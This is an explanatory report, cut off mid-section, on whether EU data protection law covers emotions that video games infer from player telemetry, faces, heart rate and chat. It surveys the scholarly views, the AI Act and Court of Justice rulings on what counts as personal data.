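# Does the GDPR protect inferred emotion? Emotion data, player signals and EU law

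## What emotion data is and how games infer it

Emotion data is information about what a person feels or is thought to feel. The person may state it, as when a player ticks "frustrated" in a survey after a match, or a computer system may infer it from their face, voice, pulse or ordinary behaviour. Computer scientists also call it affective data, and its study affective computing.

The European Union's main law on information about people is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. It gives people rights over data about them and puts duties on whoever uses that data, with stricter rules for a short list of sensitive categories, such as health and religion. Emotion is not on that list, and none of the regulation's definitions mentions it. Lawyers therefore disagree about how far the GDPR protects information about a person's feelings when a machine inferred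 it and the person never disclosed it.

Video games are among the best settings for inferring emotion. A game controls what happens to the player, records the reaction many times a second and can change in response. Many games also earn money from small purchases during play, so a studio has a commercial reason to want to know how the player feels at a given minute. The Spanish data protection authority (AEPD) and its Belgian counterpart, in *Recommendations and best practices for data protection in video games* (2026), put the number of players worldwide at more than three billion.

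Much of the legal argument depends on the difference between observed and inferred data. Observed data is what a system records directly, such as a button press at 21:14:03, a pulse of 104 beats a minute, or a sentence typed into chat. Inferred data is a conclusion that a model draws from those records, such as that the player is frustrated. Melhart, Togelius and colleagues (2023), in *The Ethics of AI in Games*, class emotion data as inferred. They note that behaviour is fairly easy to log, whereas a feeling usually has to be extracted with sensors and machine learning. The player rarely sees the result and can hardly correct it if it is wrong.

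The line between recorded and inferred data is less clear than it sounds. The two authorities list facial expressions among the things games record, but software that reports a raised eyebrow has already interpreted a grid of pixels. Going from the eyebrow to "frustrated" is a further interpretation, and both steps involve some guesswork.

### The affective game loop

Researchers use a four-phase cycle, the affective game loop, to describe games that respond to players' feelings. *Affective Game Computing*, a survey by Yannakakis and Melhart (2023), calls the phases elicitation, sensing, detection and adaptation.

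In the elicitation phase the game provokes a feeling. Opponents, levels, music, lighting, story and a run of defeats can all do this, usually several at once. One of the survey's examples is StartleMart, a game for patients with post-traumatic stress disorder. It is set in a supermarket, which these players already find mildly stressful, and it adds war sounds or flashback scenes according to how stressed the patient is. Games have an advantage over most other settings in which a machine might try to read emotion, because the software has exact data on what it has just done to the player. Yannakakis and Melhart regard that context as critical, since nobody can interpret a reaction without knowing what caused it. The Spanish and Belgian authorities note that some people call games "rich natural laboratories" for the same reason.

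The next step is sensing, in which the game or an attached device records how the player responds. StartleMart measures skin conductance, which rises with sweat. Other games record only what the player does with the controller.

In the detection step, a model estimates the player's emotional state from the recorded signals, producing inferred data from observed data.

In the adaptation phase, the game uses that estimate to determine what happens next. In *Left 4 Dead*, a 2008 zombie shooter by Valve, a component called the AI Director tracks how the players are doing. It changes the number and position of the zombies, the pacing and the sound to keep the players near a tension curve that the designers set in advance. The new situation provokes a new feeling, and the cycle repeats.

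The loop does not determine the purpose of the adaptation. Melhart and colleagues observe that the adaptation may maintain, amplify or change the player's experience. The same estimate of frustration could lead to an easier level, a hint, a break reminder or a special offer, and the player would have trouble telling which of these the estimate had prompted.

### Signals and the feelings that models read from them

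In this report, a player signal is anything a game can record about a player. Most player signals come from telemetry, the continuous automatic logging of inputs and events during play. The AEPD guide describes how this works. Developers build an analytics company's software kit into the game, and whenever an event occurs, the kit sends a small packet to a remote server with a label such as "level_start" or "shop_visit". In online games, the game server also keeps a log, which is often fuller because the server tracks every player's position and actions. Together, these systems usually capture dozens of parameters a second. Developers can also turn logging of particular events on or off remotely for some regions or groups of players, without a software update.

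The guide lists signals from play, including the speed, strength and accuracy of each input, movement, fights, scores, error rates, how long and how often someone plays, and when they pause. It also lists recordings of voice and text chat, and bodily signals such as facial expressions, pupil dilation, eye movements, head pose, heart rate, breathing, sweat, and the pitch and volume of the voice. The two authorities call these bodily signals "biometric data", but under the GDPR that term covers only data that allows or confirms the identification of a particular person.

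According to the same guide, companies use these signals to infer stress or distress, fun, frustration, confidence, disappointment and valence, meaning whether a reaction is positive or negative. The guide also lists inferences about aggressiveness, aversion to risk, whether a player is frugal or impulsive with money, and physical and mental health.

Games can infer emotion from the body, the voice or play behaviour. Exciting or tense events raise activity in the sympathetic nervous system, which readies the body for action, and this shows in the skin and sometimes in the face. Voice models analyse pitch, volume and stumbles in speech. Play behaviour is the most indirect source. Yannakakis and Melhart note that a player who has stopped pressing buttons may be bored, but may equally be planning the next quest or talking to a friend on the phone. Body sensors give more direct evidence of emotion,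 but they are noisy, get in the way of play and are missing from most homes. Play telemetry is always available, which is probably why it matters most in commercial games.

### From a log file to a score

A raw log is of little use to a model, so engineers first condense it. They divide the time-stamped events into windows, such as the last ten minutes, and calculate a few numbers for each: defeats in a row, deaths per minute, accuracy compared with the player's own average, and the delay before pressing "play again".

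The model is then trained on examples labelled with emotions. Players may rate their own feelings during or after a session, or observers may watch recordings and rate the players' emotions. These labels are the system's only information about what anyone actually felt, so when it infers a current player's emotions, it is extrapolating from the people in the training data.

In training, the software looks for the function that best reproduces the labels from the numbers. The AEPD guide mentions two common types of model, XGBoost and long short-term memory networks (LSTMs). XGBoost adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. An LSTM processes the sequence step by step and carries forward a summary of earlier steps, so it can detect a gradual build-up.

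A much simpler model, with made-up weights, is enough to show where a score comes from. Let *L* be the number of defeats in a row and *D* the player's deaths per minute above their own average. The model computes

z = −2.2 + 0.8·L + 1.0·D

and squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1 with the logistic function, p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). A player with three straight defeats and 1.3 extra deaths a minute gets z = 1.5 and therefore p ≈ 0.82. After two defeats, with the same death rate, the score would have been about 0.67. If the studio has told the game to act on anything above 0.8, the third defeat tips it over.

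In a model of this type, 0.82 is the estimated probability that this stretch of play belongs with the stretches that people labelled "frustrated". It does not measure how frustrated the player is. Other models do try to predict an amount, but Yannakakis and Melhart criticise this approach because people are bad at putting consistent numbers on their feelings. They prefer models that learn rankings, for example that tension is higher now than a minute ago. All three designs can produce a number in a database, and a reader cannot tell from the number alone which kind it is.

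### A running example, with four variants

This example uses an invented free-to-play shooter, which costs nothing to download and earns its money from in-game purchases. Player accounts are pseudonymous, so the studio's logs contain a long random identifier for each player and no name. A player loses three matches in a row. A model scores the player's frustration at 0.82, and the in-game shop shows a powerful weapon at a discount.

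The example has four variants, which differ only in what the model uses to arrive at the score.

| Variant | What the model uses | What the player has to own or switch on |
|---|---|---|
| A | Telemetry only: inputs, deaths, defeats, pauses | Nothing; logging runs in the background |
| B | Telemetry and webcam images of the face | A camera, with permission for the game to use it |
| C | Telemetry and heart rate | A headset with a heart rate sensor |
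| D | Telemetry and the content and sound of voice and text chat | Chat, and a microphone for the voice part |

The score, the offer and the effect on the player are the same in all four. A rule based on the type of input may still treat A and B very differently, but a rule based on the conclusion, or on what the studio does with it, would give no reason to.

### Products, patents and prototypes

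Parts of this example are on the market. Others exist only in patents, which show that a company has had an idea and wants to own it, but not that the company uses it.

The clearest example is *Nevermind*, a horror game by the studio Flying Mollusk that becomes more dangerous as the player's stress rises and eases off when the player calms down. According to the game's *Heart Rate Sensors* page, the Windows and Mac versions can read emotion through a standard webcam, using Affectiva's software, or take signals from a heart rate sensor, though the game also works without either. Its Steam page lists the Apple Watch and a Garmin chest strap among the supported devices. Ordinary customers have therefore been able to buy the kind of sensing in variants B and C for years. *Nevermind* is an unusually open case because the game advertises this sensing and people buy it to have their fear measured.

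The game's history also shows how much an "inference" depends on design decisions. Erin Reynolds, who founded the studio, wrote in a guest post for Affectiva that the game had been responding to bodily signals, and that when the team added the webcam, it had to decide which facial emotions should stand in for fear, stress and anxiety. Another team could have chosen different emotions, and the game would then have responded differently to the same facial expression.

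Variant D has been deployed on a far larger scale. Rockstar Games, the publisher of *Grand Theft Auto Online*, monitors the game's voice chat with ToxMod, Modulate's system for flagging likely abuse to human moderators. Rockstar confirms this in its *Voice Chat Moderation in Grand Theft Auto Online FAQ*, last updated in February 2026. ToxMod also gives voice clips an anger score between 0 and 1, where 1 means near-certainty that the speaker is angry. For Modulate's *Voice Moderation in Grand Theft Auto Online*, a case study based on 2025 data, the two companies averaged the scores of 20,000 players over three-minute intervals and joined them to records of what was happening in the game.

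Players with high anger scores were up to 50% more likely to log off within the next fifteen minutes. Anger scores were up to 50% higher among players who had heard abuse in the previous five minutes. Failed missions and repeated deaths hardly changed the scores. That casts some doubt on the invented shooter's model, which relies on those events, although a player can be angry without sounding it. The findings are correlations, and Modulate, which sells moderation, stresses that the study looked at patterns across the population and did not evaluate individuals. Still, the study linked inferred emotion to play records and to whether players log off, which is commercially interesting. Variant D would make the same link live for a single player and connect it to the shop.

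The publisher Activision added ToxMod to *Call of Duty* in 2023, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Hearing the Problem* (2025). Modulate's *CalTech x Activision Research* describes the system as detecting emotion, volume, intent and context in the game's voice chat. As in *Grand Theft Auto Online*, the system analysed emotion to find abuse.

Variant A resembles an older game, *Left 4 Dead*, which estimated the intensity of players' experience from play alone but did not use the estimate to sell them anything. The link between player data and sales appears mainly in patents. In *Unfair play?* (2019), King, Delfabbro and colleagues searched Google's patent database for game patents that mention microtransactions (small in-game purchases). They found 429 and kept the 13 that dealt with how a system induces players to buy. Twelve of the 13 described collecting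 player data to tailor offers to the individual. One patent describes adjusting an item's price to each player's likely price sensitivity, based on factors such as experience and progress in the game. Another describes a system that sorts players by how much they are likely to pay, then shows players who have never spent money the offers that similar players accepted. An Activision patent covers matching a novice against an expert so that the novice will want the expert's weapon.

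Melhart and colleagues cite this study as evidence that companies use player data to time their offers, and add a forecast that emotion models could improve the timing. King and colleagues' examples of player data are purchasing habits, available funds, item preferences and inventory, and do not include emotion. Some of the patents do describe offers triggered by particular behaviour, as in variant A, but without using the word "frustration".

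That word has since appeared in patents with a different aim. Berlik's (2026) *Sony chce zapobiegać porzucaniu gier. Nowa technologia wykryje frustrację graczy*, a 1 December report on a Polish games site, describes a Sony patent for predicting when a player is about to give up. The system compares the player's progress, behaviour and equipment with those of people who quit, and offers a guide or lowers the difficulty before the player does the same. Another Sony patent, covered in Notebookcheck's *New Sony patent uses generative AI to tweak game difficulty*, would adjust the challenge to the player's emotions. Both systems offer help rather than goods, but the first would be almost exactly variant A if it offered a discount instead of a guide.

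*Fostering Emotional Perspective-Taking* (Fan, Hartveld and Sivak, 2026) presents *Rekindle*, a virtual reality story that responds to the player's facial expressions. *Rekindle* is a university research project, but it runs on a headset anyone can buy, the Samsung Galaxy XR, which tracks the wearer's face without a separate webcam, as Northeastern University reports.

None of these cases involves a game inferring a player's feeling and then using it to target that player with a sales offer. The closest accusation came in a lawsuit against the publisher Electronic Arts, which alleged that the company used its patented difficulty adjustment to push players towards loot boxes, paid packages with random contents. The lawsuit ended in dismissal. It is hard to say how reassuring this is, because an offer triggered by an emotion score would look like any other offer and studios guard their models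 as trade secrets. King and colleagues point out that many companies avoid patents because patents make inventions public.

### The legal vocabulary

The GDPR is an EU regulation, so it binds people and companies in every member state without a national law to put it into effect. It opens with 173 recitals, numbered paragraphs that explain the reasons for the rules in its 99 articles. Recitals are not binding by themselves, but courts use them to interpret the articles. The Court of Justice of the European Union in Luxembourg has the final say on what the text means, and it usually rules when a national court sends it a question during a case.

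National data protection authorities, such as Spain's AEPD, enforce the GDPR. They take complaints, investigate, and can fine a company up to 20 million euros or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Together with the EU's data protection supervisor, they form the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which publishes guidelines on how to read the GDPR. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but a company that ignores them takes a risk.

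Under the GDPR, the controller is whoever decides why and how to process personal data. In the invented shooter, this would be the publisher, the studio, or both jointly. Article 4(1) defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. It lists online identifiers among the things that can make someone identifiable, so the studio's logs may be personal data even if they contain no names. Article 4(4) defines profiling as automated processing that evaluates aspects of a person, such as behaviour, interests or economic situation.

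Article 9 of the GDPR contains a closed list of sensitive types of data, known as special category data: racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, genetic data, biometric data used to identify someone, health, sex life and sexual orientation. It prohibits processing such data unless one of ten exceptions applies, the best known being explicit consent. A frustration score could fall under Article 9 only through one of these categories, most plausibly health.

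## Three views on whether the GDPR is enough

Most lawyers who have written about emotion data agree that it is usually personal data and that Article 9's list omits it, but they disagree about how much the omission matters. The ethicist Marcello Ienca and the lawyer Gianclaudio Malgieri think the GDPR's general duties can make up for most of it. Andreas Häuselmann, who wrote his doctorate in law at Leiden University, wants new legislation that specifically protects emotion data. In 2021, Europe's data protection authorities asked for a near-total ban on using AI to infer emotions, whatever category the data belongs to.

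### Ienca and Malgieri: look at the processing

*Mental data protection and the GDPR* (Ienca and Malgieri, 2022) covers more than emotion. It defines mental data as any data that someone can organise and process to infer a person's mental states, whether cognitive, affective or conative (to do with wanting and intending). The origin of the data does not matter. A brain scan counts if someone can infer a mood from it, but not if it shows only anatomy. The invented shooter's log of defeats and button presses also counts, because a model can turn it into a frustration score.

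They acknowledge that a system may detect that someone is afraid without detecting what the person is afraid of. They still think this limited information deserves strong protection, because people have thoughts they have never voiced and plans they have not carried out.

Ienca and Malgieri concede that Article 9 does not treat emotions as sensitive data in themselves, although they read "health data" broadly enough to cover a healthy mental state as well as an illness. If a social media platform processed its users' moods lawfully and openly, Article 9 would not apply unless someone could show a link to health, sexuality or belief. They call this a "clear conceptual and normative gap". Other scholars had blamed the gap on companies' declared purposes, arguing that data becomes sensitive only when a company says it wants it for a purpose such as healthcare. Ienca and Malgieri disagree. They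 argue that Article 9 covers data "revealing" protected facts, so context counts whatever the company intends, and that the gap exists because Article 9's list of protected categories is too short.

Ienca and Malgieri nevertheless find the GDPR adequate, because most of it does not depend on the list. Every controller needs a legal ground under Article 6, and a game company would probably try "legitimate interests", which means weighing its own interest against the effect on the player. They think commercial detection of mental states generally fails that test, given the risks of manipulation, discrimination and exploitation of people's weaknesses. That leaves consent, which must be freely given. Consent is more believable when the person wants the monitoring for their own sake, as a buyer of *Nevermind* does. A company that wants to target people with offers has a harder time proving that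 their consent is free. A company also breaks the rules if it collects mental data to help people monitor themselves and then reuses it commercially. A studio would face a similar objection if it logged defeats to match players of equal skill and later used the same log in its shop.

Ienca and Malgieri's argument centres on the data protection impact assessment, a written analysis that Article 35 requires before any processing likely to put people's rights at high risk. EDPB guidelines list warning signs, and they argue that two of these are enough to make the assessment obligatory. One sign is "sensitive" data, in a looser sense than Article 9's. The guidelines mention location data, financial data and life-logging apps, and Ienca and Malgieri add mental data by analogy. Other signs are scoring, systematic monitoring, innovative technology and vulnerable people. Ienca and Malgieri treat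 vulnerability as something that comes and goes, so it includes a temporary weakness that a company discovers and exploits.

Variant A, which uses telemetry alone, meets this test easily. The studio scores its players, monitors them constantly and picks a weak moment to make an offer. This holds even though the only input is button presses and the studio labels the score "likelihood of quitting" rather than naming an emotion.

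Ienca and Malgieri call their version a Mental Data Protection Impact Assessment. The controller first describes the processing, including the logic of the technology, and then tests whether it is necessary and proportionate to its purpose. Next, the controller assesses the risks to people's fundamental rights and proposes safeguards, which may include auditing and redesigning the model. If no safeguard is good enough, the controller can turn to the data protection authority, which may advise it or impose obligations. The necessity test would be awkward for the invented studio, which would have to explain in writing why selling a discounted weapon requires knowing that a player is frustrated.

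Ienca and Malgieri find the GDPR adequate for reducing risks, but they also say that mental data should have a higher standard of protection, for example under Article 9. They use the impact assessment to compensate for the lack of that protection. Their argument is therefore about making the best of the existing text, and it depends heavily on a document that the company writes about itself and does not have to publish. A studio that skips the assessment or does it badly may never be challenged unless an authority happens to check.

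### Häuselmann and others: the missing category

In a 2021 journal article, Häuselmann drew a gloomier conclusion from the same gap. According to Leiden University's *Article on Affective Computing by Andreas Häuselmann published in IDPL*, he found that the law does not treat emotional data as sensitive despite its nature, and that EU data protection law is "not necessarily fit for purpose" when applied to affective computing. *EU law and emotion data* (2023), which he wrote with Fosch-Villaronga, Alan Sears and Lex Zard, makes the case more fully.

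That case begins with the harms of inferring emotion. People choose whom they show their feelings to, and a machine that infers those feelings takes the choice away. The larger worry is manipulation, meaning hidden influence that exploits weak points in how someone makes decisions. One example is close to the invented shooter game. An advertiser learns that a person is sad and shows them an advertisement for a video game. The person subscribes without knowing why they saw it, and loses money and then time. In another example, an airline charges more to a customer who seems anxious about ticket prices. Poorer customers are more likely to be anxious, so the practice would cost them most.

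Article 9's list of special categories is closed and does not include emotion data, but the data that a system uses to detect emotion may still qualify. Heart rate, blood pressure and skin conductance are health data, because the GDPR's recitals include a person's "physiological" state in that category. Face and voice data do not get this protection unless the company uses them to identify someone.

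The results for the running example are strange. In variant C the studio needs an Article 9 exception, in practice explicit consent, to process the player's pulse, but the frustration score calculated from it is ordinary personal data. In variants B and D neither the signals nor the score gets special protection, because the studio already knows which account it is dealing with and does not need the face or voice to identify anyone. Their scheme does not cover variant A, because the survey they follow sorts emotion recognition into text, sound, images and bodily signals and leaves out play behaviour. By the same reasoning, play behaviour would get no special protection either.

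Häuselmann and Fosch-Villaronga also doubt that the ordinary rules make up for this. Regulators' guidance requires a company to tell people only the purpose and category of inferred data. The studio could write "emotion data, used to personalise offers" in its privacy notice without telling a player that it had marked them as frustrated. Rosalind Picard, the computer scientist who founded affective computing, held that people should be able to see which emotion the machine has recognised, and the four lawyers call the omission a loophole. The right of access, which lets people request the data a company holds about them, narrows the loophole for players who think to ask.

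Their other complaint is about accuracy, which the GDPR requires of personal data. In a test they cite, eight commercial programs for reading emotion from faces were right between 48% and 62% of the time, and did worse on spontaneous expressions than on posed ones. Newer models may well score higher, but even a perfect score would only show that a program's answers matched the test's labels.

Their conclusion is that emotion data "merits specific protection". They do not draft the provision.

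#### The version in games research

Melhart and colleagues make a stronger version of this claim in games research. They write that emotions "do not enjoy legal protection to the same extent as other personal data", and cite Häuselmann's 2021 article for it. According to Leiden University's summary, that article makes a narrower point, that the law does not class emotional data as sensitive. Emotional data therefore has less protection than health data, but the same protection as other personal data, such as a player's purchase history or email address. A studio that holds a frustration score tied to an account needs a legal ground for it, must keep it secure and must delete it when it is no longer needed.

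Melhart and colleagues can be read more charitably, because elsewhere in the paper they say that the law protects inferred information much less than information that companies collect directly. The disclosure loophole gives that some support. They also make a practical point that the legal articles miss. A somewhat inaccurate profile can still work well enough in an adaptive game, so a studio has little commercial reason to correct it. The accuracy rule then depends on players who do not know about the error, or on outside auditors who cannot see the model. This is a good argument that protection is weak in practice, but it does not show that the law gives emotions less protection than other data.

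#### Can a court add to the list?

Häuselmann (2024) argues in his doctoral thesis, *EU privacy and data protection law applied to AI*, that courts cannot repair the omission. Article 9 contains none of the phrases, such as "for instance", that lawmakers use to leave a list open, and the Court of Justice does not let a provision's context or purpose override clear and precise wording. He therefore considers new or revised legislation "unavoidable", but concludes that the existing framework should be adjusted rather than replaced. He counts mental data among the six most urgent of 55 problems.

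His notion of mental data is close to Ienca and Malgieri's, and he cites them. So both sides describe the same data, see the same gap and would like to close it, but they disagree about how bad things are in the meantime.

A more basic objection is that lists of sensitive data are a mistake. The Dutch scholars Lokke Moerel and Corien Prins point out that an email address is harmless until it is combined with a password, and conclude that the law should focus on what companies do with data. Daniel Solove, an American privacy scholar, goes further. He argues that machine learning can infer sensitive facts from almost anything, so nearly all personal data falls into the special categories, and the law should regulate use, harm and risk instead. *What is so special about special categories of data?*, a panel at the Brussels privacy conference CPDP, discussed whether data can be "intrinsically"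 sensitive or only in view of its purpose and context.

Häuselmann answers that the GDPR already accounts for context. Lawmakers deliberately included the word "context" in the recital on sensitive data, and the Court of Justice has held that Article 9 also covers data that reveals a listed fact indirectly, such as a partner's name that discloses someone's sexual orientation. This is a fair answer for the categories already on the list, but for emotion it seems to make Solove's problem worse. If lawmakers added emotion to the list and the Court read it as broadly as the other categories, any log that could reveal a feeling might become special category data. Almost any log of play could reveal one, so a studio might need explicit consent just to record that a player had lost.

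The Centre for Information Policy Leadership's *Simplification that Delivers* (2026) warns that broad readings of "personal data" and "special categories" use up compliance effort that should go to the risks that matter. The think tank's corporate members have an obvious interest in narrower definitions, but broad readings do divert effort in this way.

Adding emotion data to the special categories in Article 9 might also do little for many players. Ienca and Malgieri note that the article leaves commercial companies with only one usable exception, explicit consent, and that consent in this market is weak because few people read the terms and the terms explain little. Many players would simply tick one more box when they start a game. The change would mainly help those who refuse, though it would help everyone if authorities policed the quality of consent more strictly than they do now.

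The most definite proposal so far is Elisabeth Steindl's. In *The Classification of Mind Data under the GDPR* (2025), a chapter of the book *A Datafied Mind*, she proposes a new special category of "mind data". She argues that the law should protect the information itself, regardless of which technology or bodily signal produced it. This matters for text, because Article 9 does not apply when a system infers a state of mind from someone's writing, unless the data also falls into another protected category. Her argument has become more pressing now that so many people type to large language models, as Cambridge University Press' *When minds are turned into data* (2026) notes. In the invented shooter, the new category would cover the typed chat of variant D and, by the same logic, the telemetry of variant A, without anyone having to show that a face or a pulse was involved. It would also face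 the same difficulty with logs of defeats, unless the definition covered only systems that set out to infer a mental state.

### The data protection authorities: restrict the inference

Some of the GDPR's own enforcers have asked for a general ban on using AI to infer emotions. In June 2021 the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees the EU's own institutions, commented on the first draft of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The main text of their *Joint Opinion 5/2021* (2021) has one sentence on emotion, which states that using AI to infer a person's emotions is "highly undesirable and should be prohibited", except in certain well-specified cases, namely for health or research, with safeguards and in compliance with data protection law.

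Read literally, the sentence covers all four variants of the shooter, because it does not mention faces, biometric data or any other kind of input. It also makes no exception for people who consent.

The two bodies give no separate reasons for this sentence, but the paragraphs around it suggest some. They want the law to forbid intrusive AI that affects human dignity, some of which the Commission had only classed as high-risk. They also want a ban on systems "whose scientific validity is not proven", such as the lie detector. They object to bans that apply only when someone can show harm. The draft prohibited certain manipulative systems only if they caused, or were likely to cause, physical or psychological harm, and the EDPB and EDPS warned that limits of this kind could make the prohibitions "meaningless in practice". The shooter's player, for example, probably loses a few euros, which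 few people would call psychological harm.

Unlike the other two approaches, a ban of this kind avoids having to decide whether a random player identifier makes someone identifiable, or whether frustration has anything to do with health. It applies whenever a studio infers an emotion in order to sell something.

The 2021 text prohibits the inference itself except for two purposes, although people often describe this position as regulating use. It would presumably prohibit the sensing in *Nevermind*, even though players want it, because the game is sold as entertainment and fits neither exception. It would also prohibit a studio from using the same detection to offer a struggling player a hint. A rule against selling to people at a moment when a system has detected frustration would be much narrower and would not affect *Nevermind*.

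The AI Act, adopted in 2024, does not go as far as the authorities wanted. It prohibits systems that infer emotions in workplaces and in education, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* stresses that all of the prohibition's conditions must be met for it to apply. The prohibition does not cover someone playing at home, except perhaps a professional for whom the match is a job.

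The authorities still criticise emotion recognition, but in milder terms than in 2021, when they called for a ban. In July 2025 the Dutch data protection authority called emotion recognition with AI "dubious and risky" and asked for strict regulation, according to MLex's *Using AI for emotion recognition is ‘risky,’ Dutch privacy regulator warns* (2025). It was concerned about the technology's use in customer service, smartwatches and language models, and about the contested assumptions such systems make about how people express emotion.

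### Four questions that divide them

Four questions decide how much of each position survives.

One question is whether an inferred emotion is personal data at all. Häuselmann and Fosch-Villaronga describe a billboard at Piccadilly Circus in London that chose advertisements by the age, gender and mood of passers-by, and note that some EU authorities seem to accept that data on the mood of unidentified shoppers falls outside the GDPR. The shooter's players differ because they have a persistent identifier, but a studio could argue that a random string of characters identifies nobody. If that argument succeeded, neither Ienca and Malgieri's impact assessment nor any new category in Article 9 would apply, because both exist only within the GDPR. A ban in the AI Act would still apply, since that law also covers systems that process no personal data.

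If the score is personal data, it may also be sensitive data under the current list. Ienca and Malgieri think that emotions may be sensitive when a company detects them with biometric tools such as facial recognition, while Häuselmann and Fosch-Villaronga say they are not, so long as the company is not using the face to identify anyone. The other possible ground is that the score is health data, which depends on how much a bad mood after three defeats reveals about a person's health.

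The ordinary rules may also not work in practice. Ienca and Malgieri rely on companies to weigh interests honestly and assess their own risks, and the evidence on compliance in games is not encouraging. Melhart and colleagues cite a review of serious games (games for purposes such as health care, education or hiring), which found that two years after its adoption, the GDPR had had little to no effect on the research community. The review covered researchers, who have less to gain from a frustration score than publishers do.

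Other laws might fill the gaps the GDPR leaves. In 2023 Häuselmann and Fosch-Villaronga thought the draft AI Act would not reach manipulation that makes people lose only money or time, as in the shooter's case. They saw more promise in the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, which requires platforms to disclose the main parameters behind the advertisements they show. But a platform that used emotion as a secondary parameter might not have to disclose it.

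## Is an emotion inferred from play personal data?

A frustration score is almost certainly personal data when the invented shooter's publisher holds it. The answer is less clear when an analytics supplier knows each player only by a code, or when a game computes the score on the player's console and never sends it anywhere. Those cases depend on Article 4(1), which defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person", and on a few judgments in which the Court of Justice has interpreted that definition.

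A natural person is a living human being, as opposed to a company, and this part of the definition rarely causes trouble. A cheat program that plays by itself has no feelings, so an emotion score inferred from its play describes nobody. If a boy loses three times on his sister's account, the defeats are logged as hers and his frustration is recorded in her profile. That record is wrong, but it is still about an identifiable person, so the definition covers it.

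"Any information" is just as broad, and it covers a number between 0 and 1. The studio's better argument would be that 0.82 is not information "relating to" the player, because it is a model's guess about a stretch of play and not an established fact about the player.

### Opinions and wrong guesses

In *Nowak* (C-434/16, 2017), the Court of Justice decided that a trainee accountant's exam answers and the examiner's comments on them were his personal data. The Irish professional body that set the exam had refused to give Peter Nowak his script because it did not consider the script personal data. The Court held that the phrase "any information" in the definition of personal data includes opinions and assessments as well as objective facts, and that information relates to a person if its content, purpose or effect links it to them. Nowak's script met all three tests because it reflected what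 he knew, the examiners used it to judge his ability, and the result affected his chances of entering the profession.

The frustration score also has all three links to the player. Its content is a claim about the player's state of mind, its purpose is to help the studio decide how to treat that player, and its effect is a discount on the player's screen. Any one link is enough, so the purpose and effect would suffice even if the studio disputed the content on the grounds that 0.82 is strictly a probability about a stretch of play. Both links would also remain if the studio renamed the database column "quit_risk".

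A score can be wrong and still be personal data. The GDPR gives people a right to have inaccurate personal data corrected, which would be pointless if inaccurate data were not personal. The Court's example in *Nowak* was an exam body that mixes up two scripts and attributes one candidate's answers to another. The same reasoning applies to the sister whose profile includes her brother's defeats.

An older judgment, *YS* (C-141/12, 2014), seems to favour the studio. People who had applied for residence permits in the Netherlands asked for the internal "minute" in which an official had explained the draft decision on their case. The Court held that the facts about them in the minute, such as name, date of birth, nationality and religion, were personal data, but that the legal analysis was not. At most, the analysis was information about how the authority applied the law to the applicant's situation.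 A studio could similarly argue that a player's defeats and deaths are the player's data, but that the score its model derives from them is the studio's own analysis.

This argument is weaker than it looks. In *YS* the Court relied on the purpose of the right of access, which is to let people check that data about them is accurate and lawfully used. An applicant can check a date of birth, but challenges a legal argument by appealing against the decision. In *Nowak* the Court distinguished *YS* on this ground, because a candidate can sensibly check whether an examiner's comments record the evaluation correctly and whether the exam body still needs to keep them. Whether a player is frustrated is a question of fact about the player, who is better placed than anyone to say whether the model is wrong.

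Under *YS*, the model itself is probably not personal data, because the weights in the invented formula and the threshold for showing the offer describe no particular player. An explanation of why this player's third defeat pushed the score over the threshold is harder to classify, since it mixes facts about the player with the studio's reasoning. The Court has not ruled on an emotion score, but it would have to depart substantially from *Nowak* to find that one does not relate to the player.

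### Whose ability to identify the player counts?

Most of the litigation concerns the remaining words, "identified or identifiable". Under Article 4(1), indirect identification is enough. Under recital 26, whether a person is identifiable depends on all the means reasonably likely to be used to identify them, "either by the controller or by another person", taking into account cost, time and the available technology.

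Studios often rely on pseudonymisation, which means replacing names with codes and keeping the key that links the two in a separate place. Recital 26 treats pseudonymised data as information on an identifiable person if somebody could use the key to link it to that person. It leaves open whether the data is personal for everyone as soon as anyone holds a key, or only for those who can access the key.

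In *Breyer* (C-582/14, 2016), the Court took a middle position. Patrick Breyer objected to German federal websites storing their visitors' IP addresses. These were dynamic addresses, which change with each new connection, and only the visitor's internet provider knew whose they were. The Court held that the addresses could be personal data for a website operator that lacked some of the identifying information, if it had means reasonably likely to be used to obtain the rest. It would not have such means if the law prohibited combining the information, or if the time, cost and labour required made the risk of identification insignificant. German law, however, appeared to let operators go to the authorities after a cyberattack, and the authorities could get the visitor's name from the provider. If so, the addresses were personal data for the operator.

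The Court took a similar approach to codes in *IAB Europe* (C-604/22, 2024). IAB Europe, an association of online advertising companies, had designed a standard string of characters that records which kinds of tracking a user has agreed to. The string does not name the user, but the Court held that it was personal data for the association because someone could combine it with an identifier such as an IP address, and its members had to give the association identifying information on request. The association did not need to hold that information already.

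*EDPS v SRB* (C-413/23 P, September 2025) then made explicit that the same data can be personal for one holder and not for another. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had invited shareholders and creditors of Spain's Banco Popular to comment on whether they should receive compensation. It sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte with a code in place of each name, and only the SRB had the key. The European Data Protection Supervisor objected that the SRB had not told the commenters that Deloitte would receive their data.

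The Court held that a personal opinion relates to its author without further analysis, which presumably also applies to a player's typed chat in variant D. It also held that pseudonymised data is not personal data in every case and for every holder. It may not be personal data for a recipient that cannot reverse the coding or identify people by other means, such as cross-checking with other information. However, the duty to tell people who will receive their data depends on whether the organisation collecting it can identify those people at the time of collection. The SRB could identify the commenters, so it had to tell them about Deloitte whether or not Deloitte could identify them.

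According to the data protection authorities' guide for games (the AEPD guide), personal data in games includes any information that distinguishes one player from the others and lets the game treat that player differently. The guide calls this "singling out", which does not require the player's name. For example, a persistent random player ID can let a game aim personalised loot at one individual. The guide also warns that an anonymised playing style, such as a distinctive rhythm of sniper shots, can single someone out.

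The term "singling out" comes from recital 26, which mentions it as one *means* of identifying a person, whereas the guide treats it as sufficient. The Court has not gone that far. In *Breyer* it could have relied on the fact that an IP address singles out a visitor, but it looked for a route to the visitor's name. In *EDPS v SRB* it asked whether Deloitte could attribute the comments to the people who wrote them. The guide's reading suits games better, since a frustrated player spends the same amount whether or not anyone in the chain knows who they are. But it is guidance, and a supplier would have a reasonable case for challenging it in court.

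### Four places where a score can sit

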